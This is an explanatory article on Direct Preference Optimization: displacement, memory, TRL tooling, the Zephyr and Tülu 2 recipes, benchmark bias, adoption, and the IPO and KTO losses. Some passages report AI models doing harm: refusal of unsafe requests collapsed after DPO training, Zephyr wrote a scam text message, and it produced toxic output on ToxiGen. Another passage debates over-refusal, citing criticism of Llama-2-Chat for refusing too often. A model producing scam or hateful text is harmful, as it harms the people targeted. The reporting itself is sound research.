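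Catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which DPO shifts probability to answers with the opposite meaning, occurred in an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation starts with the fact that a model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector with that token's stored vector. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between the two stored vectors. Because the two words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may happen to point towards "Yes".

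For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, which they call CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but that count did not predict which groups' chosen responses would lose probability.

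Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals, so most pairs contrasted similar responses, like "No" and "Never". DPO instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked even better.

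### Is displacement normal, and does it matter?

Some displacement is common. According to the current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, DPO usually widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than by making chosen ones more probable. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −437. That run made 1,000 passes through the data, while TRL's default is three, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to ordinary use. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses also become less probable on test data, so the effect isn't confined to training pairs.

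*From r to Q* (2024) argues that we should expect this fall. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, so the chosen responses resemble its own. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio between any other policy and the reference model is negative, by the same property of KL divergence used in the derivation. So once training changes the policy, the chosen responses should lose probability on average. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through SFT.

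*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points to a different cause, which it calls the squeezing effect. Public datasets contain many rejected responses that the model being trained would almost never write. Making these even less likely mostly shifts probability to whatever the model already favours, and the chosen response can become less likely too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this pattern in Pythia-410M. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to the updates that make rejected responses less likely, and proposes changing the optimiser.

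If squeezing is the cause, pairs written by the model itself should do less harm, because its own rejected responses are less improbable. But the models in the refusal experiment had written their own pairs, and their refusal rates still collapsed. Using the model's own pairs probably helps when the problem is improbable rejected responses, but does little when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike.

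The derivation of DPO doesn't rule out displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under a mild assumption, the best solutions to that objective leave each of those responses with at most 37% of its original probability. A model that minimises the loss may therefore have solved this second problem instead of the intended one.

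It is less clear how much harm displacement does in practice. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability can easily go to wrong ones. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. Pipano and colleagues designed a loss, SquaredPO, to resist displacement, and it performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. If displacement had been doing serious damage in that setting, reducing it would probably have helped more.

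A fall in the total can also overstate how much the response changed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens. In outcome B, if a single token became 20 times less probable and the others stayed the same, the total would fall from −50 to −53.

### How much memory does DPO save?

By a common estimate, training every weight of a model with Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes, so a 7B model takes 112 gigabytes when trained and 14 when frozen.

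| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a separate value model | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| PPO with a value head | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO with reference log-probabilities computed beforehand | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |

These totals are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that all the models are the same size. They leave out activations (the intermediate results stored during training to compute gradients) and the extra memory PPO needs to generate text.

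DPO needs half the memory of full PPO because it drops one trained model and one frozen one, and this ratio holds for any number of bytes per parameter. But TRL's PPO trainer in 2023 used a value head, which adds very little to the policy's memory use. On these figures, DPO saves only about 10% compared with that trainer. Memory may therefore have mattered less to TRL's early DPO users than the usual comparison suggests.

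Computing the reference log-probabilities beforehand reduces peak memory by only about 11% when the developer trains every weight, because gradients and optimiser data take up most of the space. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* puts the reduction at 50%, which would be right if the two models' weights were the only things in memory.

Many users avoid these totals with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The trainer can then switch the adapter off to get the reference model's probabilities, so one copy of the model serves as both the trained model and the reference. The tutorial *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO and synthetic data* (2025) gives settings for training an 8B model this way on a GPU with about 24 gigabytes, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each. Still, Hugging Face had published a guide to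 RLHF on a GPU that size before DPO existed.

### Why DPO fits an ordinary trainer

DPO's clearer benefit is that it doesn't generate text during training. The Trainer class in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running language models, repeatedly takes a batch from a fixed dataset, computes a loss and updates the weights. DPO fits this loop because the responses are already in the dataset. PPO has to generate responses, score them and estimate advantages before it can compute a loss.

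TRL's DPOTrainer is a subclass of Trainer, so it reuses Trainer's code except where DPO needs something different. It inherits support for logging, saving checkpoints, training on several GPUs and training LoRA adapters. Its maintainers didn't have to rewrite these features, and people who had fine-tuned a model with Hugging Face's tools already knew most of the settings. They could also give the trainer an ordinary language model, with no value head.

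The same design makes other losses easy to try. In version 0.7.10, users could switch to several alternatives by changing one argument, and the current trainer accepts 15 loss types. The library could therefore offer some of DPO's successors without adding a separate trainer for each.

Inheriting from Trainer also gave TRL's DPO code at least one unsuitable default. Version 0.7.10 took its learning rate from Trainer's general settings, which default to 0.00005. Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.000001, so anyone who left the setting alone trained at 50 times that rate, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the optimisers also differed. TRL's maintainers have since given DPO its own default of 0.000001.

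### What stays hard

Even with that default, the learning rate needs attention. The 2025 tutorial recommends a rate 10 to 100 times lower than for SFT. Zephyr, the model that made DPO popular, was trained at 0.0000005. For adapters, Hugging Face suggests about 0.00001, because those weights are trained from scratch.

$\beta$ is harder to judge from the numbers on the screen. A margin of 7 gives a loss of 0.40 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which leaves plenty of pressure to widen the margin, but a loss of only 0.03 when $\beta$ is 0.5, which leaves little. A larger $\beta$ therefore tends to keep the model closer to the reference model. Hugging Face gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks but 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

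The tutorial tells readers to watch the reward margin, and to consider raising $\beta$ or changing the learning rate if it isn't growing. But TRL multiplies the margin by $\beta$ before logging it. The same change in the model is logged as 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and as 3.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a larger margin after raising $\beta$ doesn't necessarily mean that training is going better.

A PPO run can also measure how far the model's new responses have moved from the reference model and adjust the penalty during training. Offline DPO can't do this because it generates no new responses. Lambert describes DPO's KL distance as static, because $\beta$ and the dataset determine the training target from the start.

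The preference pairs should also resemble what the model writes, so TRL's early documentation recommended beginning with SFT. Rafailov and colleagues advised training on the chosen responses first if the model that had produced the pairs wasn't available. When developers use LoRA for this SFT step, the reference model must include the SFT adapter. TRL's documentation offered three ways to do this: one wasted memory, another could reduce performance by 1 to 2%, and the third required loading the adapter twice under different names.

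Developers can get a closer match by having their own model write the pairs, but then they have to generate text after all. The tutorial's author sampled four solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, marked correct ones as chosen and wrong ones as rejected, and got about 1,900 pairs. Training on them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by 5 points to 59%. This is one run by one person, but it shows that DPO doesn't have to make a model worse at mathematics. This method is also simpler than PPO, because the model generates the text once, before training, and anyone can reuse the file of pairs.

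Much of the remaining difficulty in DPO is choosing a dataset and a few numerical settings, so one developer can reuse another's recipe, as Lambert's team did for its 70B model.

Copied settings don't help much with reading the logs, however. TRL reports a reward for the chosen response, equal to $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model. In the worked example, this reward is 0.3 in outcome A and −0.3 in outcome B, although the margin and loss are the same in both. The chosen reward can also turn negative in normal training, so a newcomer who sees this may stop a healthy run. Lambert shows an Olmo 1B run in which the margin widened while the chosen log-probability drifted down.

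Ignoring the sign of the chosen reward can also be a mistake. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length on a test where agents handle airline, retail and banking tasks. One run scored 0.01 in banking, and another lost abilities it already had in airline and retail. Across the 16, a positive chosen reward was a better guide to which version to keep than the margin or the share of pairs ranked correctly. The chosen response was a correct action, so making it less likely probably hurt the agent's performance. The career prompt has many acceptable responses, so a negative chosen reward is much weaker evidence of a problem there, and the developer would have to read what the model now writes.

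## How did DPO get from a paper to a standard tool?

Rafailov and colleagues published the DPO paper in May 2023 and released their training code. Kashif Rasul, who later helped train the first DPO model to attract wide notice, wrote a trainer for TRL, and Hugging Face shipped it in version 0.5.0 that summer. The method appears as "Direct Policy Optimization" in the release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, a mistake that suggests how new it still was. The same release fixed bugs in the PPO trainer, so the maintainers had added DPO without abandoning PPO.

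On 8 August Hugging Face published a guide to tuning Llama 2, Meta's open model family, with DPO. LLaMA-Factory added DPO the same month. On 30 August Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, published *RLHF and alternatives* (2023), a tutorial that used TRL's trainer.

At that point nobody had released a DPO model that drew much attention, and the main comparisons with PPO came from DPO's inventors. Toolmakers and tutorial writers took up the method anyway, as one would expect if its convenience attracted them. But writing a tutorial on DPO didn't commit anyone to using it, and for two more months this activity produced little that people remember.

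### Two slow months

Lambert, who worked on both of the models that made DPO well known, wrote in Interconnects in November that the community had taken longer than expected to reach that point. He again blamed the learning rate, and added that for months people had mostly tried to reuse recipes from PPO. Zephyr, the first of the two models, used a learning rate of 0.0000005. The rate that TRL's trainer had inherited was 100 times as high, and Lambert's usual default in machine learning, 0.0003, is 600 times as high.

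Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, and its preference data, UltraFeedback, also appeared only in the autumn. A developer who guessed the right learning rate in August would still have had to use an older model and other data. TRL's documentation at the time pointed users to a set of human-labelled pairs from Anthropic.

It is hard to say which shortage mattered more, because Zephyr's developers fixed them at the same time. Neither they nor the team that copied them reported any runs at higher learning rates. Still, the delay is evidence against the simplest ease-of-use explanation for DPO's spread, that people needed only a working trainer.

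### Zephyr's recipe

The breakthrough came from Hugging Face itself. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best open base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. The first model they trained made capitalization errors and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

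The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models. GPT-4 rated the answers on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instruction. For the career prompt, GPT-4 might give the four answers average scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer that scored 8 as the chosen response and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They didn't always use the worst answer because they wanted more variety and a harder task for DPO.

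Instead of paying labellers, developers could download tens of thousands of comparisons from UltraFeedback, none of them labelled by a person. They can also use the dataset for PPO by first training a reward model on it, but with DPO they can pass it directly to the trainer.

Tunstall and colleagues ran one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT and three epochs of DPO. They used TRL, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and 32 pairs in each batch. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which were high-end GPUs at the time. That is at most 64 GPU-hours, well within the budget of a university group.

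They tested the result mainly on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores every answer out of ten. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval the larger model was slightly ahead, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Zephyr remained much weaker than commercial models in mathematics and coding.

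### How much did DPO add?

Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of the recipe left out. They trained the models in the first four rows below for one epoch per stage, and the last row is the finished model.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
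| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| Finished Zephyr (three epochs of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

Without SFT the model did terribly, in part because it never learned the format of a conversation. After answering a question, it kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

Extra SFT on the top-rated answers made the model worse, so DPO's gain probably came partly from the contrast with rejected answers, not just from showing the model good ones.

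Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO's gain as large on both benchmarks. That is fair for MT-Bench, but the first epoch added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, where each score had a margin of error of about 1.2. The AlpacaEval score rose clearly only with longer training. By then the model ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a warning of overfitting (memorising the training data), but its scores did not fall on either benchmark. Lambert cautions that the small MT-Bench differences between training lengths may be noise, and that the team simply chose the highest score, as research labs often do.

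Much of Zephyr's lead over Llama-2-Chat comes from its base model, Mistral 7B. After SFT alone, Mistral 7B scored 6.64, close to the larger model's 6.86, and DPO then took Zephyr past it. Mistral's own chat version, which Tunstall and colleagues list as trained without any preference stage, nearly matched Llama-2-Chat with a score of 6.84.

None of these runs used PPO. The paper's closest comparison with PPO is Xwin-LM 7B, which its developers trained using PPO on AI feedback. It scored 6.19 on MT-Bench, but it was built on Llama 2, so its lower score may have little to do with PPO.

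### Tülu 2 copies the settings

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington tested the recipe again in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They applied Zephyr's learning rate, $\beta$, batch size, number of epochs and preference data to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but used their own SFT data, a mixture of 326,154 examples from many sources. They were surprised that settings chosen for a 7B model gave stable training at all three sizes.

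The 70B model, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, was the largest DPO model yet released. Training it took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's machine learning chips, called TPUs, so DPO at this scale was still well beyond a hobbyist's means. The table shows each model's scores before and after DPO. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and the last column gives the average length of the AlpacaEval answers.

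| Size | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | TydiQA | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 1,248 → 1,437 |
| 13B | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1,034 → 1,414 |
| 70B | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points, about as much as the smaller models had gained from the team's improved SFT data. The 7B model didn't improve on MT-Bench. Zephyr was the same size and used the same preference data and nearly the same settings, so its gain on that benchmark probably came partly from Mistral or UltraChat.

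Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed. The multilingual score fell sharply in the two larger models, and Ivison and colleagues suspect this was because both stages of training used mostly English text. The 70B model's average over all seven tests in their main comparison fell slightly after DPO, from 73.8 to 72.1, though a developer who wanted a pleasant English chatbot would still have preferred the DPO version.

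### A short loss without a ready-made trainer

Tülu 2's developers added DPO to a version of EasyLM rather than using TRL. EasyLM is an open training framework written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Google had given them free computing time on its TPUs, and Lambert mentions that TRL didn't support much of AI2's hardware.

So TRL's trainer can't have made DPO easy for this team. Ivison and colleagues say they chose DPO because it is simple to implement, and they recommend it for large models because it avoids the engineering that PPO requires. EasyLM needed little change beyond the few lines of the loss and some work on logging. PPO would have taken far more work, on hardware for which they had fewer ready-made tools.

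This is some of the clearest testimony that ease mattered, because it comes from people explaining their own choice at the time. However, it concerns DPO's short loss function, so it is little help in understanding people who depended on a finished trainer.

TRL still contributed indirectly to Tülu 2, since Zephyr's developers had used it to find the settings that AI2 copied. Lambert was also an author of both papers, and both teams thanked two of DPO's inventors, Eric Mitchell and Rafael Rafailov, for advice. Other developers saw DPO succeed twice within a month, but the second team had unusually good access to what the first team knew.

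### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also graded answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Suppose it favors long answers with a friendly opening and many bullet points. In the career example, it would give such an answer the top rating, and DPO would train the model to write similar answers. GPT-4 would then give the new model higher benchmark scores, whether or not a person who has lost enthusiasm for their job would find its answers any better.

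Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They write that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it (trained on its output) and answers that are long but possibly wrong. Lambert went a little further and suggested counting the overlap as a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

Length is the easiest part of the problem to check. DPO made Tülu 2's answers 15% longer at 7B and 40% longer at 70B, and AlpacaEval's maintainers had already added an official disclaimer about such biases. But length can't fully explain the win rates. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7B Tülu 2 model after DPO, yet Zephyr's win rate in Ivison and colleagues' tests was only 86.3%, against 85.1% for Tülu 2.

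The 86.3% is lower than the 90.6% that Tunstall and colleagues had reported for Zephyr on AlpacaEval. The benchmark did not specify a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, so Ivison and colleagues chose one and used it for every model. The change of judge may explain the gap, which is almost half as large as some of the gains people were crediting to DPO.

UltraFeedback was also contaminated with test data. Ivison and colleagues found that it included prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Zephyr had the best TruthfulQA score of the 7B models in its paper, but because of this overlap, that result means very little. AI2 released a copy of the data without those prompts.

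Judge bias probably made preference tuning on GPT-4's ratings look better than it was. It doesn't obviously explain why DPO pulled ahead of PPO, since a PPO model trained on similar ratings would get the same benefit. Xwin-LM's developers used PPO with AI feedback, and their models did very well on these benchmarks. The bias favoured models trained on cheap AI-labelled data, and DPO happened to be the method most visibly associated with that data.

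### Was it luck?

Lambert thought luck played a large part. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published in Interconnects in December 2023, he wrote that it seemed "up to chance that the models that broke through are with DPO", although he also credited UltraFeedback and DPO's simple implementation. He noted that some PPO models were strong, and he attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to the data and a search for good settings, not to the choice of optimiser.

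Xwin-LM's PPO models and the DPO versions of Tülu 2 both started from Llama 2 and have similar scores, which supports his view.

| Size | MT-Bench, Xwin-LM (PPO) | MT-Bench, Tülu 2 (DPO) | AlpacaEval (%), Xwin-LM | AlpacaEval (%), Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.19 | 6.27 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 13B | 7.01 | 7.00 | 91.0 | 89.5 |
| 70B | 7.53 | 7.89 | 95.8 | 95.1 |

The two teams used different data, and the 13B Xwin-LM model gave answers almost twice as long, so the comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm is better. But a developer comparing leaderboard scores in late 2023 had no strong reason to prefer DPO. Two other groups, Starling's developers and Nvidia's HelpSteer team, were reporting disappointing results with it.

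Xwin-LM's developers drew criticism for how little they disclosed, and their work was hard to reproduce. Hugging Face published Zephyr's code, data, settings and tutorials, so others could start reproducing it right away. Argilla retrained Zephyr on a corrected version of UltraFeedback and released the result as Notus. If Xwin-LM's developers had been as open as Hugging Face, PPO might have kept more of its following, though a PPO recipe would have been longer and harder to copy.

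"Chance" may also be too strong a word for how Hugging Face came to use DPO. Tunstall and colleagues cite seven people as TRL's authors, and six of them also wrote *Zephyr*, including Huang, who led the PPO reproduction described earlier. Few open groups can have known TRL's PPO trainer better, but they still built their best-known model with DPO. They liked that training needed no human annotation or sampling and took only a few hours. They also maintained a DPO trainer and wanted to train a chat model quickly.

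Lambert's point is more convincing about the timing. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback came out within weeks of each other, when DPO had a trainer but no famous model had been trained with it. If they had come out in April, Hugging Face might well have used PPO with them instead.

### What people used the recipe for

Tunstall and colleagues say they wanted the recipe to produce helpful chat answers and did not consider safety, such as whether the model would produce harmful text or advise on breaking the law. When they asked for a scam text message, the model wrote one both before and after DPO. The message it wrote after DPO offered a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a note that it was for educational purposes.

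Zephyr did very badly on ToxiGen, a test designed to provoke hateful text about particular groups. Ivison and colleagues ran it on a range of chat models, using another model to classify each response as toxic or not.

| Model | Toxic responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023 version) | 27.7 |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 7.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0 |

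DPO can't be the only cause, because Tülu 2 was trained with DPO on the same preference data and became less toxic. Lambert suspected the filtering of UltraChat. Tunstall and colleagues had removed replies such as "I do not have emotions" and "I don't have opinions" to stop the model from sounding evasive. A model trained on few such replies may be less likely to decline a hateful request. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Zephyr and Tülu 2 also had different base models and quite different SFT data.

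People disagreed about whether a high score was a fault. Lambert thought some toxicity was acceptable in downloadable weights as long as developers added filters to the finished product, and that a score below 0.5% probably meant too much filtering. Users had ridiculed Llama-2-Chat for refusing too often, so Zephyr's readiness to answer may have been part of its appeal to them. Neither judge benchmark was designed to penalise that readiness.

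### From two models to a default

In November 2023 Lambert had not yet heard of a company offering a DPO model through its API, and he knew of at least one that had tried the method and decided against it. In December the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of the best-known open models of its time. Phan's *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* lists Mixtral among the models whose developers used DPO. Until then, the evidence for DPO had come from a library's own maintainers and a non-profit institute, whereas Mistral was a company with a commercial product to protect. Phan also notes that the DPO paper was among the best papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference held that December.

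Smaller companies were also adopting DPO. On 29 December the chip maker Cerebras released BTLM-Chat, a version of its own small model trained with DPO. In *Fine Tuning Language Models Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Cerebras' researchers describe RLHF as a complex and costly process of training several models, and say that DPO matches its quality with a simpler method. They accepted that the two were equally good and chose the cheaper one. Many other adopters probably reasoned the same way, so it would not have mattered to them that nobody had yet shown DPO to be better.

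TRL was quickly expanding its support for DPO. piwheels, an index of Python packages, dates version 0.7.5 to 22 December 2023. The release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*, list three variants of the loss in the DPO trainer. Axolotl added DPO through TRL around January 2024. On 23 January, eight months after the DPO paper, *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024) showed how to run DPO on one GPU and score the result on MT-Bench. Its title presents DPO as the ordinary way to do RLHF.

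Later toolmakers seem to have thought that a library should include DPO. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used deep learning framework, included it in its torchtune library, where one command starts DPO training of an 8B Llama model on a single GPU. In March 2026 Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other post-training tools. Five of the nine offered DPO, and two of them, OpenRLHF and torchtune, offered no other method of its kind. Only LLaMA-Factory relied on TRL for it, so several teams had written or maintained DPO code themselves.

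Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also still uses Zephyr's preference dataset, UltraFeedback, in its first DPO example, now with a small Qwen 3 model. Newcomers who follow the example therefore start with the dataset that happened to be available in October 2023, whether or not it suits what they want to build.

### How many people use it?

Hugging Face said in March 2026 that TRL was being downloaded 3 million times a month. Quentin Gallouédec, a TRL maintainer, added that people had published more than 130,000 models trained with the library. These are large numbers for specialist software, but they cover TRL as a whole and don't show how many people used DPO.

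A download is one computer fetching the package. Automated systems often reinstall software on every run, so a single project can account for thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy may account for one. Someone who installs TRL may want only its SFT trainer.

GitHub stars and monthly downloads rank libraries differently in Hugging Face's own comparison. LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, while TRL had 17,800. But LLaMA-Factory had about 26,000 downloads a month, less than 1% of TRL's total. Many of its users may install it directly from GitHub, and the download count doesn't include those installations. Torchtune still had about 371,000 downloads a month, although its last release was eleven months old.

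One public registry of software packages recorded 2.4 million downloads of TRL in a month but found only 47 packages and 52 code repositories that list it as a requirement. Hugging Face says that most uses of TRL are private and that the projects depending on it are largely invisible. Both the download count and the count of dependent projects could be far from the true number of users.

The 130,000 public models are a closer measure of actual use, because somebody trained each one. But the total covers every method in TRL, including SFT and GRPO. It may also count dozens of versions from one person's experiment and miss hundreds of models that a company trained but never published. It leaves out Tülu 2's DPO models, the most prominent of November 2023, because AI2 trained them with its own JAX code.

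Hugging Face's site lets users search for models by tag, but TRL has automatically tagged models with their training method only since version 0.7.5. According to Safety, a company that tracks changes in Python packages, version 0.7.6 replaced the single tag with several. Piwheels dates both versions to 22 December 2023. Earlier models, including Zephyr, have a method tag only if somebody added one by hand, so tag counts are least reliable for the months in which DPO caught on.

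They are also unreliable for comparing DPO with its successors. TRL tagged models automatically according to the trainer used, so a model tuned with the IPO or KTO loss in the DPO trainer would probably have been tagged as DPO when it was uploaded.

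## Did KTO, ORPO and the other successors spread on their merits?

Researchers began publishing replacements for DPO when it had only just caught on. Lambert remembers that working on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as working on reinforcement learning did a year later. Four of the replacements, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, became well known. Each addressed a fault its inventors had found in DPO, and most of those faults were real. But fixing a real fault doesn't necessarily produce better models, and most people could judge a method only by the version in their training library.

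### IPO and the margin that never stops growing

Suppose every labeller prefers the concrete career advice to the platitudes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference means an infinite gap between the two scores. No model can reach an infinite gap, so DPO's loss keeps falling a little as the margin widens. Raising $\beta$ weakens the pressure to widen the margin but never removes it. Ordinary preference datasets are prone to this problem because most pairs appear once with one label, so a unanimous preference looks the same in the data as a nearly even split.

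A Google DeepMind team published IPO (identity preference optimisation) in October 2023 to deal with this. Its loss for one pair is

$$\left(\text{margin} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where the margin is the same quantity as in DPO's loss. (The inventors write $\tau$ for $\beta$.) Training now has a finite target, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the earlier worked example the margin had reached 7. DPO would go on widening it, while IPO would bring it back down.

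IPO needs the same preference pairs and the same two models as DPO. The case for it was mainly theoretical. Argilla describes a demonstration with three options, ranked from best to worst. DPO drove the best option's probability almost to 1 however strong the regularisation was, whereas IPO's result changed with that strength, as it should. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, answered with a one-page note that defended DPO and proposed modifications.

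Neither side had shown that this kind of overfitting hurts chat models. Zephyr had shown signs of it, but its benchmark scores had not dropped.

### KTO and the thumbs-up button

IPO still needs preference pairs, and running a chatbot doesn't naturally produce them. The company usually shows each user one response and may get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up on career advice and another user's thumbs-down on a bread recipe don't make a preference pair, because the responses answer different prompts, so DPO can't learn from them.

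KTO can. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1 - v(x,y))\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta(\ell(x,y) - K)\big) & \text{thumbs-up} \\ \sigma\big(\beta(K - \ell(x,y))\big) & \text{thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

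Here $\ell$ is the response's log-ratio to the reference model, $w$ is a weight, and $K$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training is meant to move $\ell$ above $K$ for liked responses and below $K$ for disliked ones.

KTO scores each response separately, so its loss can differ between the two outcomes that had the same DPO loss. In outcome A, the chosen response had become more probable (a log-ratio of 3) and the rejected one less probable (−4). In outcome B, both had become less probable, with log-ratios of −3 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 1, the summed KTO loss is 0.83 in outcome A and 0.85 in outcome B, so KTO favors the better outcome, A, but only slightly.

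$K$ is hard to measure properly because that would require generating new responses during training, which offline methods avoid. TRL instead pairs each prompt with a response to another prompt in the same batch, so the career question might be followed by the bread recipe, and computes the probabilities the two models assign to these mismatched responses. This is a rough substitute, since a model would hardly ever answer a question about work with a recipe.

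KTO's default loss also requires each GPU to process at least two examples at once, because it estimates $K$ from mismatched prompts and responses. Hugging Face recommends at least four per step, and accumulating gradients over many small steps doesn't fix a poor estimate. Someone with long responses and a small GPU may therefore find KTO harder to run than DPO. TRL offers a variant without $K$ for data in which the liked responses are better than what the model already writes.

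Real feedback is often lopsided, and the weight $w$ corrects for that. For 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, Hugging Face's advice implies a weight of about 7 to 9 for each disliked response. Like DPO, KTO is sensitive to the learning rate. At the usual $\beta$, the documentation's recommended maximum for most models is 0.000001.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that KTO matched or exceeded methods that train on pairs of responses, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Matching them is a good result because KTO doesn't use information about which responses were paired. If it does as well with less information, a developer who has both pairs and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has little reason to switch, but one who has only the ratings can now train on them.

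### How a loss became a one-word setting

DPO and IPO are close relatives. Tang, Guo and colleagues place both in one family with SLiC, the earlier direct method that never caught on. All three compute a margin between the two responses and differ in the function they apply to it. In the four-line program from earlier, only the last line changes:

```python
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * margin)        # "sigmoid", DPO
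loss = (margin - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2    # "ipo"
loss = relu(1 - beta * margin)           # "hinge", from SLiC
```

(The function `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero.) A TRL user chooses the loss by typing the word in quotation marks, so anyone with a working DPO run could try IPO by changing that word.

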